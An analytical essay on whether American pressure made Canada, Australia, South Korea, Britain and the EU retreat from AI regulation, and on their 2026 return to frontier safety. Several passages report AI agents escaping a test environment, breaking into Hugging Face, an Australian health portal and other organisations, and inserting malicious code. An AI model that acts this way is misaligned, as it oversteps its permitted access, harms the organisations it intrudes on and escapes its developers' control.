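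The decision not to bring the bill back is better evidence of a retreat. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said in his first speech in the job that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", as Global News reported. He wanted to focus on economic benefits, and any regulation would focus on data protection and privacy. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* describes this as a shift from the previous government's attempt to balance regulation with economic benefits, though Solomon also said that C-27 was "not gone". He later said he would not revive the AI part of the bill but might carry some of it forward, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws as experts warn Canada is behind*. He also promised legislation on matters such as children's data.

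Solomon gave domestic economic reasons, and no American official is known to have asked Canada to abandon the bill. But Solomon spoke while Carney was negotiating with Trump over the two countries' whole economic relationship. A minister in that position would have had good reason to avoid adding AI rules to their disputes, and to keep that motive private.

### Australia's guardrails

Australia had gone further than Canada in concluding that it needed binding rules. In January 2024 its government reported a broad consensus that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. That September, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) proposed ten mandatory "guardrails", duties to test AI systems, be open about how they work, and make someone accountable for them. The guardrails would apply to AI in high-risk settings, such as hiring,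 and to every general-purpose model. The government asked the public whether to impose them by amending existing laws, passing a framework law, or creating a new Australian AI Act.

The paper makes unusually clear how much Australia was relying on other countries. It cites the EU's AI Act and the British government's plan for an AI bill, and takes its definition of a general-purpose model from Canada's bill. Because foreign companies develop most of the powerful models, the department thought that matching other countries' rules would reduce the burden on everyone. Within five months the Canadian bill had died and the British plan had stalled. Because of Galton's problem, Australia's retreat therefore can't count as a fully independent observation.

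The first halt came soon after January 2025, when Australia's industry minister, Ed Husic, said the government was in "the final stages" of its work. While Husic was still minister, Riley reported in *Husic’s AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump* that the government had paused the guardrails, and attributed this to an American administration "headed in the opposite direction". Husic lost his post after the May 2025 election, in a deal between party factions.

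The fullest economic case against the guardrails came only later. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, was asked in December 2024 to find ways to raise productivity through data and digital technology. In its interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (August 2025), the commission said the government should pause the guardrails until regulators had checked which risks existing laws already covered. Otherwise, it argued, companies would face duplicate rules and high compliance costs for little benefit. It particularly objected to treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which could cover ordinary tools such as ChatGPT.

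Australia's Productivity Commission expected AI to add about A$116 billion to the country's GDP over a decade, and it quoted an industry group's complaint that legal uncertainty had created a "wait-and-see" effect. But the commission admitted that it was difficult to know whether such concerns had reduced investment. It also advised Australia to keep requirements beyond those of major economies to a minimum. That advice is based on competitiveness, so the argument for it gets stronger whenever a large economy deregulates.

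On 2 December 2025 the Australian government published its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws and left the mandatory guardrails "on hold", according to Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*. *Keep Australians safe*, the government's own text from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not mention the guardrails. It announces an AI safety institute to test models and advise regulators, and an agreement to develop a technology deal with the United States.

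In June 2026 Husic told ABC News (2026), "We blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He said that Trump and Musk were already attacking Australia over its social media laws and its online safety regulator, so the government decided to "duck that fight" over AI. Tim Ayres, his successor, disputes this explanation.

Husic had a grievance, was defending his own project, and was no longer a minister when the government made its final decision. But he was in office for the first pause, and he made a claim on the record that embarrasses his own party. No comparable witness has come forward in the British case. By Husic's account, the Americans were complaining about social media, and the Australians aligned their AI policy with what they expected the Americans to want.

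American industry did want more than that. According to UTS (2025), an Australian university, the Computer and Communications Industry Association tried in April 2025 to get the US government to press Australia to drop current and proposed digital regulation. The rules it named included those that make platforms pay for news. This lobbying does not show that Washington applied the pressure, and it is even weaker evidence that Washington made a demand about the guardrails.

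Husic's account doesn't easily explain why Australia kept its age limit for social media and, in 2026, published a draft law imposing a duty of care on platforms. The next day the press reported a White House statement about Australian digital policy, and an interviewer reminded the communications minister, Anika Wells, that "Canada learnt this the hard way", according to a transcript from the Department of Infrastructure. Wells defended the law. So Australian ministers were prepared to annoy Trump for rules that they and many parents cared about. The guardrails lacked such support. *Division in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Halt AI Legislation* describes unions favouring regulation, business groups and some economists opposing it, and opponents arguing that local laws would do little to curb harm.

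Then the government changed course again. In June 2026 an OpenAI model had broken into a restricted part of an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI didn't alert the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff check once a day. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies, including independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory reporting of security breaches and a new regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that the regulator would be able to impose significant penalties, and that the safety institute created under the 2025 plan would carry out the evaluations.

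Parliament has not yet passed a law to carry out these promises. They also focus more on frontier companies than the 2024 guardrails, which covered hiring tools as well as powerful models. But Australia made them less than a year after shelving the guardrails, while Trump was still in office. If fear of Washington contributed to the decision to shelve the guardrails, a serious incident was enough to overcome that fear.

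### South Korea's law

South Korea is hard for either account to explain. It depends on the United States for its defence and exports, and its manufacturers compete directly with Chinese ones, so a retreat was likely on both accounts. Instead, the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in late December 2024, about seven weeks after Trump's victory, and the law took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

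The Korean Act regulates high-impact uses such as loan screening, requires transparency for generative AI, and sets safety duties for the most powerful models. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reports that officials called the safety duties a world first. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI had taken effect five months earlier, so the claim holds only if the EU is excluded. The Act can also require large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, which is likely to affect American developers.

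However, South Korea softened the enforcement. The science ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before it would normally investigate or fine companies. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency that advises exporters, describes the ministry's approach as "minimum regulation" and says it will depart from this only in exceptional cases. The fines are also small. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* gives a maximum of 30 million won, about $20,400, for failing to label AI-generated content. That is close to nothing for a frontier developer, which the EU can fine up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

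South Korea's delay in enforcing the Act counts as a partial retreat, but it probably did not need American pressure. Yoo (2026), in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*, reports that the government set up a support desk to help companies prepare. The Stimson Center found that officials had not finished their own groundwork in 2025, and start-ups also warned about the cost of complying. This resembles the EU's trouble with late standards, except that South Korea let the duties begin and postponed only the penalties.

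### How the AI cases compare with the Canadian tax

None of the AI retreats has a public record like that of the Canadian tax.

| Measure | American demand on record | Penalty threatened | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's digital services tax | Yes, from Trump | End of trade talks | Dropped it within days |
| Britain's frontier AI bill | None known | None known | Delayed it repeatedly |
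| EU liability directive | None known | None known | Withdrew it |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, in a letter | None known | Adopted it |
| EU high-risk rules | None known, though an EU official described talks about the AI Act | Tariffs over other digital rules | Postponed them |
| Canada's AI bill | None known | None known | Let it die and did not revive it |
| Australia's guardrails | None known | None known | Paused them, then promised other rules |

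The delay of the EU's high-risk rules comes closest to fitting the US election explanation, but Trump aimed his tariff threat at other laws. The only known written demand from the US concerned the Code of Practice, and it failed.

How much the missing records matter depends on how often a demand would become public. Suppose someone starts with a 25% estimate that an American demand caused a particular retreat, and that such a demand would leave a public trace half the time. Finding no trace should lower the estimate to about 14%. This weakens the explanation but doesn't come close to refuting it, because governments can make concessions in private. Australia was arranging its technology deal with the United States in the same months that it shelved the guardrails, and an understanding about AI rules could have formed in those talks without anyone writing it down. The absence of a record is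 even weaker evidence against anticipatory alignment, which is what Husic described.

Canada, Australia and South Korea are useful comparisons because their governments faced similar pressures but responded differently. They are not a random sample of American allies, so they don't show that two in three allies retreated.

The stage each rule had reached best separates the rules that were dropped from those that took effect. The British and Canadian bills, the Australian guardrails and the EU liability directive were all unfinished, so their governments could drop them without repealing anything. South Korea's Act and the EU's general-purpose AI rules were already law, and both took effect on time. The EU's high-risk rules were also law but were postponed, which required a new law and seven months of negotiation. South Korea passed its Act in the weeks between Trump's election and his inauguration.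 If the National Assembly had been as slow as the Canadian Parliament, South Korean ministers could have dropped the bill as easily as other governments dropped theirs.

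## London and Brussels return to frontier safety in 2026

Britain and the EU returned to frontier safety in late 2026. In September Ursula von der Leyen called for slower development of frontier models. In November Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July, told MPs that AI was near a tipping point. Trump was still president and still rejected international rules.

If fear of Washington had kept European governments quiet since early 2025, they should have stayed quiet while they still had reason to be afraid, unless inaction had become more dangerous. Suppose a government acts when the harm it expects from inaction exceeds the economic damage from acting and the damage from a quarrel with Washington combined. If the expected harm from inaction had stayed the same, a reversal would mean that at least one of the other two had fallen. If it has risen a lot, a reversal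 shows only that it now exceeds the other two combined, and the expected damage from a quarrel could still have been large in 2025. The damage also depends on what the government does. A speech risks very little, whereas a law that binds American companies might bring a tariff, so it matters whether London and Brussels did more than make speeches.

### The incidents

As late as June 2026, European leaders were mostly worried about access to frontier models. Trump, citing national security, had just told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. At the G7 summit in Evian that month, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to get around the restriction. Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

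Then several AI agents broke into outside systems. In July OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed intrusions into three other organisations. In September the Australian prime minister revealed that an OpenAI model had gained access to files on a government website. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions further reports of agents attacking government bodies in the United States and Canada. According to Uuk, campaigners and researchers wrote to EU leaders in November that such systems had also attacked European IT systems.

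These incidents made frontier risk harder to dismiss. In 2024 the French AI commission had called the existential threat hypothetical. The break-in at a health statistics portal was far less serious than human extinction, but a company had actually lost control of its AI system, and the victim was a government.

Von der Leyen relied heavily on these cases in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she treated agents escaping containment or inserting malicious code as an early sign of worse to come. She also warned about models that help build more capable versions of themselves.

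The week before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had supported him, according to Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026). Von der Leyen's other argument was that if the people developing the technology were clear about this, "then we should be too".

Musk's support probably made her position less risky. He was one of the most prominent members of the coalition blamed in the US election explanation, and in May he had reportedly phoned Trump to oppose an AI order. Once he endorsed a slower pace, a European leader could ask for one without seeming to attack the American industry.

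### Washington's resistance

Trump's own position had not changed. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). When Burnham proposed a single set of global principles that month, Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported in *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. American officials argued that slowing down could help China.

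Trump's alternative was a voluntary accord that he signed with six technology companies at the end of September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. In *Can Congress Narrow the Transatlantic Tech Divide?*, Echikson and Bologa (2026) call the American approach "self-policing". The US government still has its own body for testing models, but that body's budget is about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's.

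The administration also blocked a French plan for a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. France chaired the G7 in 2026, and its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, sought commitments at two ministerial meetings in September and October, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which relays a Politico report. The Americans wouldn't join a statement with the other six countries and asked them to wait for the results of a US assessment. A White House official called the plan vaguely defined and worried that it would create bureaucracy. France could publish only a summary in its own name, and it intended to try again in December.

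Britain seems to have disagreed with the United States this time. In February 2025, the two countries were the only G7 members that refused to sign the Paris declaration. In October 2026, according to Le Hénanff, the United States was the only member holding out. If Britain had mainly wanted to stay close to Trump, it could have shared his doubts about this plan too.

The wider dispute over European digital rules also continued. After the Commission fined Google in July 2026 under its competition rules for large platforms, Trump called the fine illegal, spoke of a formal trade investigation and threatened tariffs if the EU did not reverse it. Von der Leyen gave her September speech less than two months later, so she had recent evidence that angering him could lead to trade retaliation.

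### What Brussels, Paris and other capitals proposed

Von der Leyen's proposals were modest. She said she would invite the main frontier companies to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down. She also promised joint work with Canada, Britain and others on evaluating and verifying models, early warning and AI security. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament gave her proposals a mixed response, and that sceptics noted that most of the leading developers are outside Europe.

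Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, kept seeking an international agreement despite Trump's opposition. In November she said Brussels was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again. Canada had proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders urged them to back it, and to follow up the Commission's questions to developers with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary.

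France called its 2025 summit the AI Action Summit but returned to the word "safety" the following year. On 9 November 2026, the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration in which policymakers, researchers and developers commit to building a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also call for quick results on incident reporting and verification.

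The Paris Call is less of a break with French policy than its title suggests. France had preferred codes of conduct to binding duties since 2023, and a joint declaration by governments and companies is closer to a code of conduct than to the AI Act. France became much more willing to talk about the dangers of frontier AI, but its position on binding rules may not have changed.

On 1 December, EU digital ministers discussed AI safety in Brussels. Hungary's minister wanted the EU to take a common position and initiate an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. His government had earlier proposed requiring frontier companies to have independent evaluators in their laboratories. Le Hénanff said that some parts of the world might consider AI safety their own business and not Europe's, but that she disagreed (Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*,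 in Greek). She didn't name the United States, but after the G7 talks she very likely meant it.

Newsit's *Παπαστεργίου* reports that Greece's minister wanted the AI Office to use the computing power of the EU's publicly supported AI centres to check developers' safeguards independently. This would make the understaffed office less dependent on what companies tell it. Poland's minister called for more investment and an automated response to cyberthreats, and Germany's said that Europe needed to catch up in developing advanced models.

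### Burnham's four guardrails

Burnham made his fullest statement on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He quoted a letter in which AISI said it believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The institute also told him that current safety techniques have significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

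10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

1. People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

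Burnham said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at a leaders' summit on 27 and 28 November 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

The G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so the plan depends on governments that may not want it. Trump could block the compact as he blocked the French group. Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait until November 2027, and he wanted work to start at once. But if another government vetoes the compact, the promise to seek it commits Britain to very little.

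### Words and law

Britain still has no law on frontier AI developers. At Labour's autumn conference Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made developing a frontier language model there illegal.

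John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought Narayan was overstating the position under English law. Developers can train on material they own or license, and copyright owners generally enforce their rights through civil lawsuits. Narayan's argument also leaves out the companies Labour had promised to regulate, the developers of the most powerful models. They mostly train those models abroad, where British copyright law does not stop them. The copyright dispute had helped to delay the frontier bill in 2025, and Narayan was now using copyright to explain why Britain didn't need one.

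Narayan sounded more open to legislation in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), in which he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without enforcement. The comparison is a good argument for giving the state technical expertise, but the factory inspectors had a law to enforce, while AISI still needs the companies' cooperation to test their models.

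LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* previewed that speech, listing stronger national cyber defences, more British technology and a call for companies to do more about safety, which would not legally oblige them to act. Burnham took the same approach in his November statement, asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

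He did announce funding and a cyber security bill. The Budget put another £500 million into a programme that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will toughen the rules for health, energy, water, data centres and IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill mainly concerns organisations that AI systems might attack, not the companies that develop those systems.

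| Measure | Who has to act | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen's call for a slower pace | Nobody | A speech and an invitation to talks |
| France's proposed G7 group | G7 governments | Not agreed; the United States declined |
| Paris Call | Those who joined it | A declaration |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | A proposal for November 2027 |
| British cyber security bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | Not yet law |
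| EU general-purpose AI rules | Developers of broadly capable models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The only binding rules on frontier developers in this table became law before Trump's election. Brussels had kept those rules, so in the autumn of 2026 it could put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic and send them questions without a new vote. Britain had no such law, so its return to frontier safety was mostly a change of tone. The EU changed its tone too, but it also began enforcing an existing law.

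That limits what the reversal can show about American pressure. London and Brussels were willing to contradict Trump in public and to go through failed negotiations with his officials, but nobody yet knows whether Britain would pass a law he disliked.

### The American block on British testing

In September the United States interfered with British safety testing by asking OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the White House wanted to make American systems secure before partners received the models.

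AISI did not get to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. LBC attributed this to the American request, while Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. The effect was limited, because AISI had already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and its director told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the most capable models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request after lobbying by Narayan.

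The request is better evidence of American pressure on British frontier safety work than anything from 2025. Several outlets reported it, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. It also shows that Washington can apply pressure by means other than tariffs. AISI's influence depends largely on seeing models before release, and the US government can threaten that access by contacting two or three companies.

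But by the official's account, the Americans wanted to go first, so the request does not show that Washington wanted to stop safety testing. The US had been restricting foreign access to powerful models since at least June, when Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals, and that policy was more about security than resisting regulation.

The pressure didn't make Burnham drop his plans either. He met Trump in New York on 22 September, the same week the request became public, and soon afterwards told his party conference that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. The pressure may have affected legislation more. A government that needs American goodwill to keep its testing institute useful has a reason not to impose duties on American developers. Narayan was arguing against an unnecessary bill at about the time he was lobbying for access. Nothing on record connects the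 two, and he was already reluctant to legislate in August, before the American request.

Narayan's choice of words is an even smaller hint of alignment. Trump began promoting "superintelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" in late September and told federal agencies to use it. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan spoke of entering "the age of super intelligence". He may just have been using a fashionable word, since warnings about superintelligence had filled the British press for weeks. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that EU governments, by contrast, objected in November to the term, and to risks to their regulatory autonomy, in an American plan for a wider economic security pact.

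### After the midterms

In early November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many of them had campaigned for AI safety rules. The Financial Times reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global agreement, hoping that a weakened Trump and voters' hostility to technology companies would make one more likely, according to Uuk. Von der Leyen saw the new Congress as a possible partner for talks on worldwide rules but didn't expect quick results.

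American politics clearly affected what Brussels thought it could achieve. But the midterms can't have started Europe's return to frontier safety, because von der Leyen had called for a slower pace seven weeks earlier and France had been negotiating in the G7 since September. A global agreement also needs the United States, so the EU would have followed American elections closely even if it had never been afraid of Trump.

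A change in Europe's own rules or enforcement after the US election would be stronger evidence that fear of Washington had held it back. The Commission sent more pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, three days after the election. But it had sent its first requests more than two months earlier, and the incidents were reason enough for a second round.

European politicians were also cautious about the midterm result. Echikson and Bologa point out that Trump keeps his main powers over trade, technology and foreign policy. Javier Carbonell, an analyst they quote, warned that losing control of Congress might make him more active abroad. If so, the midterms could have made a quarrel with Washington more likely.

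### Competition had not eased

The reversal is also a problem for a simple version of the shared-pressure account. If fear of economic decline had pushed frontier safety off the agenda, safety should have stayed off while that fear remained, but European leaders were as worried about falling behind as ever. At a meeting in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion of investment for its wider technological ambitions, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). She also described plans for seven very large AI computing centres, backed by around €30 billion. Soon afterwards, several European countries agreed to set up a joint frontier AI laboratory with private partners and more than €1 billion of initial funding, to reduce their reliance on American and Chinese suppliers (Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research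 lab*).

The shared-pressure account can still hold if it is stated more carefully. Economic worries make governments avoid rules that burden their own companies, but slower frontier development would mostly hold back American companies. In September von der Leyen said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from 2025, when the Commission had described European AI as essential to Europe's independence. A region with few frontier developers loses little from a slower pace and might gain time to catch up.

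Several governments had also started to treat safety as a condition for growth. The Paris Call presents its commitments as foundations for "safe adoption", and the Greek minister argued that Europe would make full use of AI only if citizens believed governments could control it.

Still, slower frontier AI development would have suited Europe in 2025 too, and European leaders didn't call for it then. Self-interest explains why the call was easy to make, but something else had to prompt it.

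### A new danger or a new prime minister?

In Britain, the incidents coincided with a change of prime minister, and Burnham treated AI safety as more important than Starmer had. He brought Narayan into the cabinet and raised it at the United Nations within three months of taking office.

But he doesn't seem to have had the plan when he took over in July. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a prominent issue since then. The comparison with other governments also suggests that the incidents mattered more than a change of leader. Von der Leyen and Virkkunen had led the EU's turn towards simpler rules, and both held the same jobs when they took up frontier safety. Anthony Albanese was prime minister both when Australia's government shelved its guardrails and when it later promised mandatory safeguards.

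The three cases aren't independent, because all three governments were reacting to the same few incidents and the same warnings from American developers. Amodei published a second essay in November proposing legislation, and EU ministers were responding partly to it on 1 December. Hungary's minister said governments should act even if the head of only one frontier laboratory publishes such an essay.

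Britain also had domestic reasons. Cyprus Mail reports that by late November the National Cyber Security Centre had told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and that the Bank of England had flagged risks from frontier models. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports Burnham as saying that the centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Days before he spoke, an attack had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline.

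Burnham said the speed and nature of that attack suggested the attackers had used AI tools, but investigators had not yet established who was responsible. In the summer's incidents, by contrast, agents went beyond what their developers intended. The attack also came two months after Burnham had begun promoting global standards, so it can explain the urgency of his November statement but not his original decision to promote them. Starmer's ministers had looked at compulsory testing before he left, and Starmer might well have made a similar speech after the same summer.
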